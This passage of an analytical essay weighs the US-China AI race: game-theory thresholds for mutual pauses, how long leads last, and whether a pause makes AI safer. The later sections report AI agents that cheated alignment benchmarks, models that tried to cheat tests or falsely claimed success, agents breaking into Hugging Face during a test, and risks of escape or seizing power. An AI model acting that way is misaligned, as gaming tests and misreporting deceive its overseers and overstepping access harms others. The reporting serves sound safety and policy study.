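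A clear lead also removes the problem of trust once C exceeds 3.6. The leader will then pause whatever the follower does. The follower would race if the leader did, but it knows the leader will pause, so it pauses too. Two equal states still need to trust each other at values of C up to 8.9. In this respect, a moderate lead makes a joint pause easier, provided that both states fear catastrophe enough.

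The follower in Subversion might accept a bargain. When C is 2 and the leader pauses, the follower gets 0.21 by racing and 0.12 by pausing, while the leader gets 0.51 if the follower races and 0.88 if it pauses. The leader could therefore give the follower benefits worth 0.1 in return for pausing, which would leave the follower slightly better off than if it raced and the leader much better off. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact of this kind, in which the follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact has to remain worth keeping for both sides, so the leader would do better to share its discoveries gradually rather than all at the start.

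Lower hostility can have the same effect. If W falls below about 0.66 in the example, the follower prefers to pause without any payment. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of when states deploy technologies before they have learned to reduce the risks, similarly finds that a follower facing only a moderately hostile rival does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. It finds the same for a follower that is not very capable. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, a complete enemy with almost no chance of winning still races whenever C is below 4.2, because racing costs it nothing. A real project would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and a state with little hope of success might well decide not to fund one.

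### How far to trust the thresholds

The threshold of 1.6 sounds low, since many people would consider human extinction far more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. But the result depends on several convenient assumptions, and the table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the two thresholds for equal states.

| Assumption changed | Mutual pause is stable above | Pausing is always best above |
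|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15% | 6.8 | 32 |
| Racing carries a 30% risk instead of 15% | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| A pause leaves a 5% risk instead of none | 2.7 | 14 |
| A state that pauses loses 10% of the value of success | 2.0 | 9.5 |

The assumed risk of 15% matters most. The paper bases it on surveys, including the 2023 survey of AI experts mentioned earlier, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. But the respondents were judging the effects of advanced AI in general, while the model requires an estimate of the extra risk from racing instead of pausing. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous whether or not developers race should use a much smaller figure.

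The table varies the risk but holds the speed gained by racing fixed. In the paper's own formulas the two move together, because a racer gains exactly as much speed as it gives up in safety. If the risk falls to 5% under those formulas, racing also becomes slower, and the thresholds are 2.9 and 5.2. Real safeguards may not follow this one-for-one trade-off, since some can be very effective with little delay and others can cause long delays for almost no benefit.

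The model also includes no loss from delay, such as postponed cures or income. The 10% loss in the table allows for some delay and doesn't change the result much, but a pause of decades, such as MIRI wants, would change it more. The model assumes that a mutual pause always ends with one of the two states safely building superintelligence. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build it at all, but the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so σ in effect measures only the luck in who gets there first.

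Another problem is that the model only lets a state choose between a complete pause and an all-out race, whereas a state that wanted to cheat would probably cheat a little. Suppose the two states are level, C is 2 and the rival has paused. Racing with a 15% risk gives a payoff of 0.45, compared with 0.50 for keeping the pause. But cutting safety slightly, with a 5% risk, gives 0.53. If states can cut safety by any amount, a mutual pause is stable only when C is above 4, instead of 1.6. The model's most encouraging result, the threshold of 1.6, therefore holds only for an agreement that makes small violations as difficult as large ones. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a middle option, in which a state continues development with more attention to safety, but they expect it to be rational only under very specific circumstances.

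The states also choose only once, and the race ends when one of them succeeds. In reality a government can pause, watch its rival and change its mind, which makes a pause less risky to try and easier to abandon. A government is also not a single player. The paper notes that an American administration faces elections every four years and may prefer a policy that helps it win the next one.

### Why the race may not be a prisoner's dilemma

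The August 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion with fewer inputs. Its game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma when the risk of catastrophe passes a threshold that depends only on how bad catastrophe is compared with victory.

The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that nuclear deterrence is a poor model for AI. A country can build nuclear weapons and keep them for retaliation, but Ash wrote that if those who fear AI are right, making it and "firing" it are the same action, so a country that loses the race has nothing to retaliate with. He concluded that the risk of catastrophe would have to be "well north of 50%" before an agreement could work.

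*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that a 50% risk of catastrophe is the right threshold for not racing only for someone who thinks a catastrophe is exactly as bad as victory is good. For someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough. Ash is right that the loser could not retaliate, but fear of defeat only makes trust harder and does not turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

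The two models agree more closely than their numbers make it appear. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, equal states value a mutual pause at 0.5. Relative to a pause, victory is a gain of 0.5 and a catastrophe at the threshold of 1.6 is a loss of 2.1, about four times as much. For the same 15% risk, the essay's formula requires a catastrophe to be 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. The ratios differ because a lone racer is certain to win under the essay's assumptions, but wins 82% of the time in the model of Roussel and colleagues.

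The two models differ much more when one side is ahead. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a mutual pause means that nobody builds superintelligence, so a lead is worth nothing during the pause and does not affect the switching point. In the other model, the pause only makes the race safe, and the leader will probably still win it. Suppose that model were changed so that nobody built during a pause, both states valued this outcome at 0.5, and a lone racer was certain to win. Both states would then keep to the pause once C was above about 2.3, whatever the lead. This threshold is lower than the 3.6 the follower needs in the original model when the lead is 0.2, but higher than the leader's, because the leader would join the original pause even if C were zero.

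Which side resists an agreement therefore depends on its terms. A slowdown that preserves each side's relative position suits the leader and gives the follower a reason to cheat. The *Global Times* made a similar complaint about Amodei's September plan. A long halt gives the follower security but requires the leader to give up its advantage.

One commenter also objected to the essay's payoffs, pointing out that a leader might see fast superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. For that leader, winning could be nearly as good as a catastrophe would be bad, and the switching point would be close to 50%. The author replied that most officials do not think about life extension when they make such decisions, though the heads of AI companies might.

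The same commenter noted that a defeated country would probably survive and might share many of the winner's values. If losing is much less bad than winning is good, both countries can prefer a race to a mutual pause when the risk of catastrophe is low. For example, if winning is worth 10, losing −2 and a catastrophe −90, and the risk of catastrophe is 2%, two countries with equal chances of winning would each expect about 2.1 from a race and 0 from a pause. Neither would want an agreement to pause, even if both could be sure that the other would keep it.

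*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also argues that the people in charge already fear AI enough for an agreement to work. Amodei and Musk have put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more. Altman has called it "not zero", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks it is probably not negligible. Even at a 10% risk, the game is a trust dilemma only for someone who considers catastrophe more than nine times as bad as victory is good. A treaty would also need governments, and these men run companies. Trump and his allies regard such warnings as overblown, so an American government that shared their view of the risk could still be in a prisoner's dilemma even if Amodei, by his own estimate, is not.

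### The inputs that decide the answer

The three models that offer an explicit choice between racing and restraint differ in what restraint means and in how much harm a second racer adds.

| Model | Mutual restraint leads to | Harm added by a second racer | Pausing can be best even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | A race at the normal pace | None | No |
| Roussel and colleagues | A safe race that one state wins | Some: the risk rises from 12% to 15% between equals | Yes, if catastrophe is costly enough |
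| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Nobody building superintelligence | None | Only if catastrophe is certain |

Negotiators can define restraint by deciding whether an agreement would keep the racers in their current order, share the benefits or stop development for everyone. Whether a second racer adds danger depends on what the loser does. If the loser stops, safety depends only on how careful the winner is, but if it carries on with an unsafe system, there may be danger even if the winner is careful, and each side has more to gain from the other's restraint.

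Companies could measure how much speed a developer gains by neglecting safety, because they know how long their tests take and how many staff and chips they use for safety work. The AI Futures Project's low estimate of how much Anthropic lost from its six-week delay suggests that some precautions slow developers very little. If racing brought only half the speed that Roussel and colleagues assume, with the same 15% risk, the thresholds for equal states would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. A full pause loses much more time than a few precautions, so companies would need to measure the lost speed at several levels of care.

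The extra risk from racing is harder to measure, because nobody can repeat the same race at a slower pace and compare the results. Researchers can at least check how often an extra month of testing has found a serious fault, and how serious those faults were. OpenAI's September pause is one case where the extra time was useful.

No experiment can establish how much a government fears catastrophe compared with defeat. Roussel and colleagues believe that the fear of catastrophe is growing. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, the declaration by 28 countries at that year's Bletchley Park summit, and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, before the current American administration took office. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a shorter essay about the paper, they accept that the major powers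 still seem to think the benefits of racing outweigh the dangers.

The models also give both governments the same view of the danger, which may be their least realistic assumption. An unworried state can draw a worried one into a race, as in the earlier example of two players with different estimates of the risk. If one of two equal states in Roussel's model puts C at only 1, the other will pause alone only if it puts C above 8.9. Raising alarm in one government may therefore achieve little while the other remains unconcerned. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects from the US-China dialogue could help, because officials in both countries would have comparable results to argue about.

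## How much the winner gains and how long leads last

In game-theory models, the modeller picks a number for the winner's advantage. In reality, that advantage depends on how long the lead lasts and what the leader can do with it. A state that waits may never catch up if a lead of a few months can turn into permanent dominance. But if the follower reaches the same point a few months later and can still defend itself, the winner gains very little by giving up safety.

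### How far apart the developers are

Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Chinese models are rarely more than six to 12 months behind theirs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models, whose weights anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the two estimates partly cover the same companies.

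The gap in computing power is much wider. *AI race needs a brake pedal*, a September 2026 opinion piece in the Korea Times, puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%. It gives no source, so these figures are best taken as rough.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. At that rate, and if national shares have stayed the same, the United States' fivefold advantage in chips means that China now has about as much computing capacity as the United States had 16 months ago. China's models trail American ones by less than that, which suggests that Chinese developers use their chips more efficiently, learn from American work, or both.

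Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* describes the same mismatch, in which the democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" on model intelligence. The paper appeared in May 2026, during a debate in Congress about export controls. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* (2026), Anthropic used the paper to tell policymakers that closing loopholes now could secure a lasting American advantage through 2028. Anthropic would benefit from such controls, but its admission that Chinese models are close does not obviously help its case.

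A country's share is also a poor guide to what any single project has. If five American companies divided their country's 75% equally, each would have 15%, as much as all of China. China could in principle pool its chips in one project, while the American companies compete with each other and use many of their chips to serve customers.

### Why the estimates differ

One reason is that people measure leads in two ways. A benchmark comparison measures how long ago the leader had the follower's current ability. For a government deciding whether to pause, how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current ability matters more. The two figures are equal only if both developers progress at the same speed. If a follower is where the leader was four months ago but progresses at half the speed the leader has since then, it will need eight months to reach the leader's current ability. Epoch's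 estimate of four months and Amodei's of six to 12 could therefore both be right.

Public comparisons also leave out companies' unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could show a jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise a steady rate of progress. The acceleration that METR found is clear only with internal models included. A company that holds back its releases can look closer to its rivals than it is, though they may have unreleased models too.

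Benchmarks can also mislead. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR finds less acceleration when it includes other developers' models, and it offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. If the second is right, some followers are further behind in practical work than their scores suggest.

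### How a lead could grow

A developer that is ahead when recursive self-improvement speeds up can gain a great deal from a short lead.

Suppose two companies follow the same path, one three months behind the other, and capability means the amount of research a company's AI can do in a day. The leader's advantage then depends on how quickly capability doubles.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage from a three-month lead |
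|---|---|
| 24 months | 9% |
| 12 months | 19% |
| 6 months | 41% |
| 3 months | 100% |
| 1 month | 700% |

The follower is three months behind in every row. If capability keeps doubling once a year, the leader's AI always does 19% more research than the follower's, which is useful but hardly decisive. If growth accelerates until capability doubles every month, the leader's AI does eight times as much research with the same three-month lead. If growth then slowed, the gap would shrink.

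A lead grows longer only if the follower cannot repeat the leader's acceleration. If a company with a three-month lead works at twice its old pace for a year while its rival stays at the old pace, the lead grows to 15 months of progress at the old pace. But the rival will presumably speed up too once its own AI is good enough, unless it has too few chips to run that AI or does not know how the leader used its AI to speed up.

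Anthropic appears to think that others could copy its methods. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said the company had removed evidence from METR's report partly because the evidence could show others how to go faster. Secrecy may therefore be protecting part of Anthropic's lead, and a leak could quickly end that part.

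Revenue can also widen a lead, because a better model earns more and the income pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues call it self-evident that this already happens within individual companies, but they expect such economic feedback loops to work more slowly than the one through research.

### Whether the research loop sustains itself

AI can speed up research without starting a runaway process. Cunningham, who works at METR, and eight co-authors therefore define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one where AI keeps increasing the pace of progress even if the number of researchers, the computing power for training and other outside inputs don't grow. Whether this happens depends on how much each improvement in algorithms helps produce the next.

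They measure that strength as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Here it is the change in the rate of discovery when algorithms become 1% more efficient:

total effect = direct effect of better algorithms on discovery + (effect of AI capability on discovery × effect of better algorithms on AI capability).

If the total is below 1, growth slows toward zero. At exactly 1, growth continues at a steady percentage rate, and above 1, the growth rate keeps rising. Because ideas become harder to find, the direct effect alone is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. A self-sustaining acceleration in AI therefore needs a large contribution from the second term.

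To estimate it, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their calculation has three parts:

- Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year, so a given proportional gain in efficiency has taken an equal proportional increase in effort.
- Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient raises the index by roughly 6.5 points.
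- For the process to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must therefore make research effort at least 2.7 times as large, which means about 15% more for each point.

The paper estimates the actual figure at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported working about four times as fast. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, and the paper considers that very likely too high. It concludes that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger.

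The gap between the estimated 9% and the 15% threshold could disappear, because the threefold figure for algorithms covers only pretraining. The paper also lists an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole model-building process, and using that in the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7%. However, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. If more effort is needed for the same progress, the loop is weaker and the threshold moves back up.

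The paper also predates METR's November findings. Anthropic's employees then estimated that the newest internal model made them twice as productive as Mythos 5 had a few months before. If total research effort had doubled, the 15% threshold would be met as long as the new model scored less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5. If staff time counts for only half of research effort, as in Cotra's calculation, the gap would have to be less than about 2.3 points. The polls are too weak to show whether the threshold was met. The doubled pace of progress that METR found doesn't show this either, because training compute kept growing and could have supplied part of the progress, even though it did not cause the acceleration.

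Bottlenecks could also stop a process that had begun to sustain itself. If training a model has two equally expensive parts and AI can improve only one of them, even making that part free would only halve the total cost. Progress would then accelerate only temporarily, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Experiments might also need more chips than anyone can supply, or capabilities might depend on data that AI cannot produce. According to Infobae, METR saw no major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

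An acceleration might also be narrow. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. Progress on those tasks could be enough to keep algorithmic research accelerating while robotics, manufacturing and political judgment advance slowly. The leader would then be far ahead on benchmarks and perhaps in cyberattacks, but would have a much smaller lead in the capabilities an army needs to occupy a country or stop a missile.

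### Why the first to arrive may not dominate

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the fullest case against a winner-takes-all race in *Against racing to AGI*. They divide AI progress into numbered levels and think it plausible that a state at level 30 could dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find this more plausible than what people who favour racing seem to assume, which is that at some level AI gives its holder a decisive advantage over everyone else, including a rival one level behind. On their account, the leader would have to open up a large gap before it could dominate the follower, and the follower has several ways to prevent this.

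A follower can imitate the leader through distillation, which costs less than discovering the same abilities. Advancing the frontier may also become harder as more computing power and data bring smaller returns. DeepSeek is an early example of a follower closing the gap. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written in early 2025, Amodei acknowledged that the Chinese company had in some respects come close to American frontier performance at lower cost, though he took this as a reason for stricter controls. mtslive's *America First* predicts that a slower American frontier would slow open models elsewhere too, so followers might find it much harder to take the lead than to stay close.

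The follower can also steal the leader's model. People generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a common five-level security scale, where level 5 can withstand the best-funded state attackers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 that any company could reach level 4 or 5 with a few months' work. A thief would still need enough chips and the skill to run and improve the model. China's smaller share of computing power therefore limits what it could do with a stolen model, though it could still learn how the model works while running fewer copies.

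Even a leader that keeps its model secret must turn it into military power, and drones, interceptors and factories take time to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on how slowly earlier general-purpose technologies changed the balance between armies. If a missile shield takes two years to build and the follower is six months behind in AI, the follower will match the leader's original model for the last 18 months of construction and can use that AI to look for ways around the shield.

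Nuclear weapons make a decisive advantage particularly hard to gain. If a country has 100 hidden launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all of them is only about 37%. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI could make submarines and mobile missiles easier to find. An advantage too small to be decisive could still frighten the weaker side into keeping its missiles ready for immediate launch.

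The rapid progress that could produce a large lead also makes loss of control more likely, and a state that loses control of its AI has no decisive advantage, however capable that AI is.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that none of these points is conclusive, and they lower the payoff from racing alone only modestly, from 4 to 3, which equals the payoff from mutual restraint. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in the sense that racing is no longer always better. If its rival holds back, a state in their table gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Any doubt about whether the rival will hold back is therefore a reason to race. Their case needs something more to break the tie when the rival holds back, such as benefits from cooperation or a greater fear of catastrophe than the table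 includes.

### Why a short lead could still be enough

Believers in a decisive advantage reply that the comparison with earlier technologies fails if AI does the inventing and the building. Amadori and colleagues set out an argument that AI could relieve a shortage of chips or energy by designing better chips and speeding up their production. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories turning out thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. The missile shield might then take a few months to build instead of two years, and the follower would have no time to respond.

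Anthropic's May paper claimed that a government could deploy new abilities in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms within "weeks, not years". Ding objects in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that armies and economies have historically absorbed general-purpose technologies much more slowly. Anthropic's estimate seems reasonable for cyberattacks, which need no factory. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test without any procurement programme. Ding is probably closer to the truth about drone swarms, because flying them in combat requires drones, trained crews and commanders who trust the system.

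Theft and imitation may also lose value when progress is fast. If capability doubles every month, a model stolen three months ago has an eighth of the leader's present ability, so a follower would have to keep stealing newer models. Meanwhile, the leader could use its better AI to strengthen its network defences, and it could stop selling access to its best model so that imitators had nothing to copy. Much of the case that leads are short therefore depends on conditions that a determined leader could change, though ending sales would reduce the income that pays for its chips.

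A leader that gained a decisive advantage could use force or threats to shut down every other AI programme. It would not need to conquer anyone, and its lead would have to last only long enough for one successful campaign. This is the strongest reason to take the possibility of such an advantage seriously, even if it is unlikely.

Anthropic's prediction of an unbeatable lead has not come true so far. In a pitch deck quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. At the end of 2026, its chief executive still describes a race in which companies are a few months apart. The prediction concerned the years after 2026, so it could still prove right.

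### What would change the estimate

Most of the disagreement concerns things that people could observe before anyone gained decisive power.

| What to watch | Would suggest that leads become decisive | Would suggest that followers keep up |
|---|---|---|
| Time followers need to match a new ability | Grows from one model to the next | Stays at a few months or shrinks |
| Research effort gained per point on the capability index | Well above 15% and rising | Below 15%, or falling as bottlenecks appear |
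| Progress when growth in computing power slows | Continues to accelerate | Slows with it |
| Chinese models after tighter controls on chips and distillation | Fall steadily further behind | Recover within a few months |
| Time from a new AI ability to a working weapon | Weeks, including for physical weapons | Years, except in cyberattacks |
| Theft of leading models | Repeated attempts fail | Rivals obtain current models |

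At present, the evidence in the first row favours the followers, while the evidence in the second is shifting towards the leader. If rivals were slow to match a single new model, that would be weak evidence of longer leads, because the length of leads has always varied. A gap that widened over three or four generations, with internal models included, would be much stronger evidence.

Outsiders cannot yet observe most of this. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also suggest a cheap survey of research managers, who would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If managers said that extra researchers would achieve little without extra chips, AI systems doing research would probably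 hit the same limit, and a country's lead in chips would matter more than a few months' lead in models.

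## Does a pause make AI safer?

A lead, a law or a treaty can give developers time, but time alone does not make AI safer. The benefit of a pause depends on how fast safety research reduces the danger and on what else happens while developers wait.

### Time for safety work

In a 2026 essay, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues for what he calls capability restraint. His basic case is that making each generation of AI safe takes time, and developers who move on too early may eventually build a system that kills or disempowers everyone. AI can do much of the safety research, but it will still need time to do it. Carlsmith thinks opponents of restraint often avoid this point. Some of them accept that in certain realistic scenarios humanity would survive only by slowing down, and he writes that their position in those scenarios amounts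 to "our plan is to die".

He wants something closer to a threshold rule, with a new safety decision at each level of capability, than to one long pause that ends when researchers have solved the problem for good. The standard could loosen if unapproved projects were catching up, since an approved project that waited too long would lose to a less careful one.

Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could probably hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling computing power. He is much less confident that this would work for decades, because algorithms keep improving, which is also why MIRI proposed limits on research. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with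 a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow this progress by taking people and chips away from algorithm research, but AI that automated the research could speed it up.

### How restraint could do harm

Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power. A national regulator can approve a technology without controlling it, as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. Rival countries have no such neutral body. International inspectors might need a new American system's technical secrets to judge whether it was safe, and American officials would expect some of those secrets to reach China. Governments could avoid this problem by merging their projects, or one country could use military dominance to impose the rules on everyone else. Either approach would give a few people enormous power. But an unrestrained race could do the same, and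 a slower one would give other institutions more time to prepare.

Restraint could also help authoritarian states, even if they took part, because a shared pause might give them time to catch up. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about extinction have been too quick to dismiss the danger of permanent authoritarian rule. Enforcing a pause through cyberattacks or bombing would risk war. Pandemics and nuclear weapons would also remain dangerous during a pause, and existing AI may make biological weapons easier to produce while defences improve more slowly.

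*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists further ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when a pause would help more. If it exempted national security, AI work could move into the military, where fewer outsiders would see it. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban.

These harms depend heavily on who pauses. A leading company that uses its lead to pause and work on safety needs no new authority over anyone, and its pause ends when a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive for that reason, but a pause of several years would need governments, and most of the dangers on both lists arise when governments are involved.

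### What the time would be for

Carlsmith's main answer is alignment research, much of it done by AI. Human researchers are few and slow, so they might need a very long pause to solve a hard version of the problem alone. During a pause, AIs doing this research would need strong models to work with and enough chips to run on. A ban on nearly all advanced AI would stop their research too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the MIRI researchers who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want to use the time instead to raise human intelligence until researchers are clever enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop the methods and the enhanced people would then have to do the research at the speed of a biological brain. A faithful digital copy of a human brain could work much faster, but he thinks the technology is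 still far off and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly.

If a pause can last only a few years, cognitively enhanced researchers will probably arrive too late to help. The pause's value then depends mostly on how much safety research AI can do.

### Whether AI can do the research

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests.

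For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator. The evaluator measured how far the method had closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. It combined scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and the evaluator disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

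The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each designing methods for seven of the faults. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea after an average search of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

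The comparison favours the agents because each automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the people could not test and improve their ideas. The target models in the main experiments were far smaller than frontier models, though more limited trials on larger models also went well. Some agents cheated, for example by secretly using benchmark data, and Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of runs in which they detected cheating. The most important limit is that people had already built good tests for every fault. When agents trained a model against a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other benchmarks.

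*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why the rest of the work is harder to hand over. Researchers cannot safely test whether a very capable AI would seize power by giving it the chance, so they have to judge from weaker evidence. People often get such judgments wrong, and an AI that learns from their approval will tend to make the mistakes they overlook. Current models already misreport difficult work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

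Combining many results is also difficult. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million, but if they share one doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 20%. Agents with the same weights and training are likely to share assumptions, so a thousand automated studies might increase people's confidence much more than their knowledge. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could lead a company to release a dangerous system even if no agent had tried to sabotage the research.

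A pause would therefore probably bring quick progress on faults that researchers can already measure. But researchers might not know when to end it, because that decision depends on the judgments that people and agents find hardest. Without a pause, the same agents would also speed up capability research, which is easier to automate because its results are easier to measure. This makes Pachocki's warning about monitoring more plausible.

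### Why a pause at level 2 may be worth more

At level 1, people do safety research at close to human speed, on models whose faults may differ from those of later systems. Amodei raised this difference as an objection to the 2023 calls for a pause. At level 2, researchers have more realistic systems to study and much better assistants. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15%, and safety research halves it every two years at level 1 but works three times as fast at level 2. A one-year pause would cut the risk to 10.6% at level 1 and to 5.3% at level 2.

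Bostrom would wait even longer before pausing. He expects a "safety windfall" once developers have the system they plan to release, because they can then test it under restrictions and use it to improve its own safety. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, perhaps a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. He therefore advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly to artificial general intelligence and pausing briefly before deploying it fully. In some of his scenarios, it is worth speeding up early work to reach the windfall sooner.

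In his models, the danger comes at launch, but a system can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A system near level 3 might escape, or someone might steal it, while its developers were still collecting the windfall. Late level 2 seems a better time for the main pause, because AI systems can already help a great deal and the next step still needs people, whom a company or government can tell to stop.

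That moment may be hard to recognise, even for evaluators with METR's access. An earlier pause would help technical research less, but it would give governments time to pass laws and prepare inspections before they needed them.

### Overhang

Critics of pauses warn that progress could jump when one ends. If developers stop training larger models while factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms, the first training run after the pause can use all the accumulated chips and improvements. This unused potential is called an *overhang*.

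At the growth rates cited earlier (about 3.3 times a year for computing capacity and three times for algorithms), developers could use about 100 times as much effective computing power after a two-year pause in training as before it. If governments froze the supply of chips but research continued, they could use nine times as much.

The jump after a two-year pause would take AI at most to where it would have been without the pause, and safety researchers would have had two extra years to work. But developers would gain two years of new capabilities at once, and nobody could learn from the systems in between. Bostrom thinks such explosive progress could be riskier than steady progress. In his most extreme case, a pause lasts until consumer hardware can run dangerous models, and governments can no longer control them.

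Supporters of a halt can reply that it could also restrict chips and research, as MIRI's draft treaty does. A freeze on new chips need not deprive safety research of computing power, since the chips that would have trained the next model could run automated researchers instead. New ideas are harder to restrict, because research into how models work can also show how to make them more capable.

Governments could also end the pause in stages. If they allowed a threefold increase in effective computing power at a time, developers would need five steps to use up a hundredfold overhang, and could test their models at each step. This works only if the pause ends by agreement, because if it collapses, developers can use the whole overhang at once.

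### How long a pause should last

The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that building superintelligence today would carry a 15% risk of catastrophe, and that every two years of pause halve the risk. After a pause of t years,

risk = 15% × 2<sup>−t/2</sup>.

The risk falls by 5.2 percentage points a year at the start, by 2.6 after two years and by 1.3 after four. Suppose also that each year of delay reduces the future's value by a fixed share, because it postpones benefits and prolongs exposure to other dangers. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in risk is larger than this loss.

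| Cost of a year's delay | Best length of the pause | Risk when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11.4 years | 0.3% |
| 1% | 4.8 years | 2.9% |
| 3% | 1.6 years | 8.7% |
| 5% | 6 weeks | 14.4% |
| Above 5.2% | No pause | 15% |

A year's delay would lose 1% of AI's benefits if, as assumed earlier, they were equal every year for a century, and 5% for someone who considers only the next 20 years. Carlsmith's figures are lower. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at roughly 0.1% a year and an average person's risk of death at 0.75%. He therefore thinks delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year. He thinks that is easy to achieve for the first few years but perhaps not for decades. He also criticises advocates who would pause over a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast it was falling, or who demand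 something like a formal proof of safety before development resumes.

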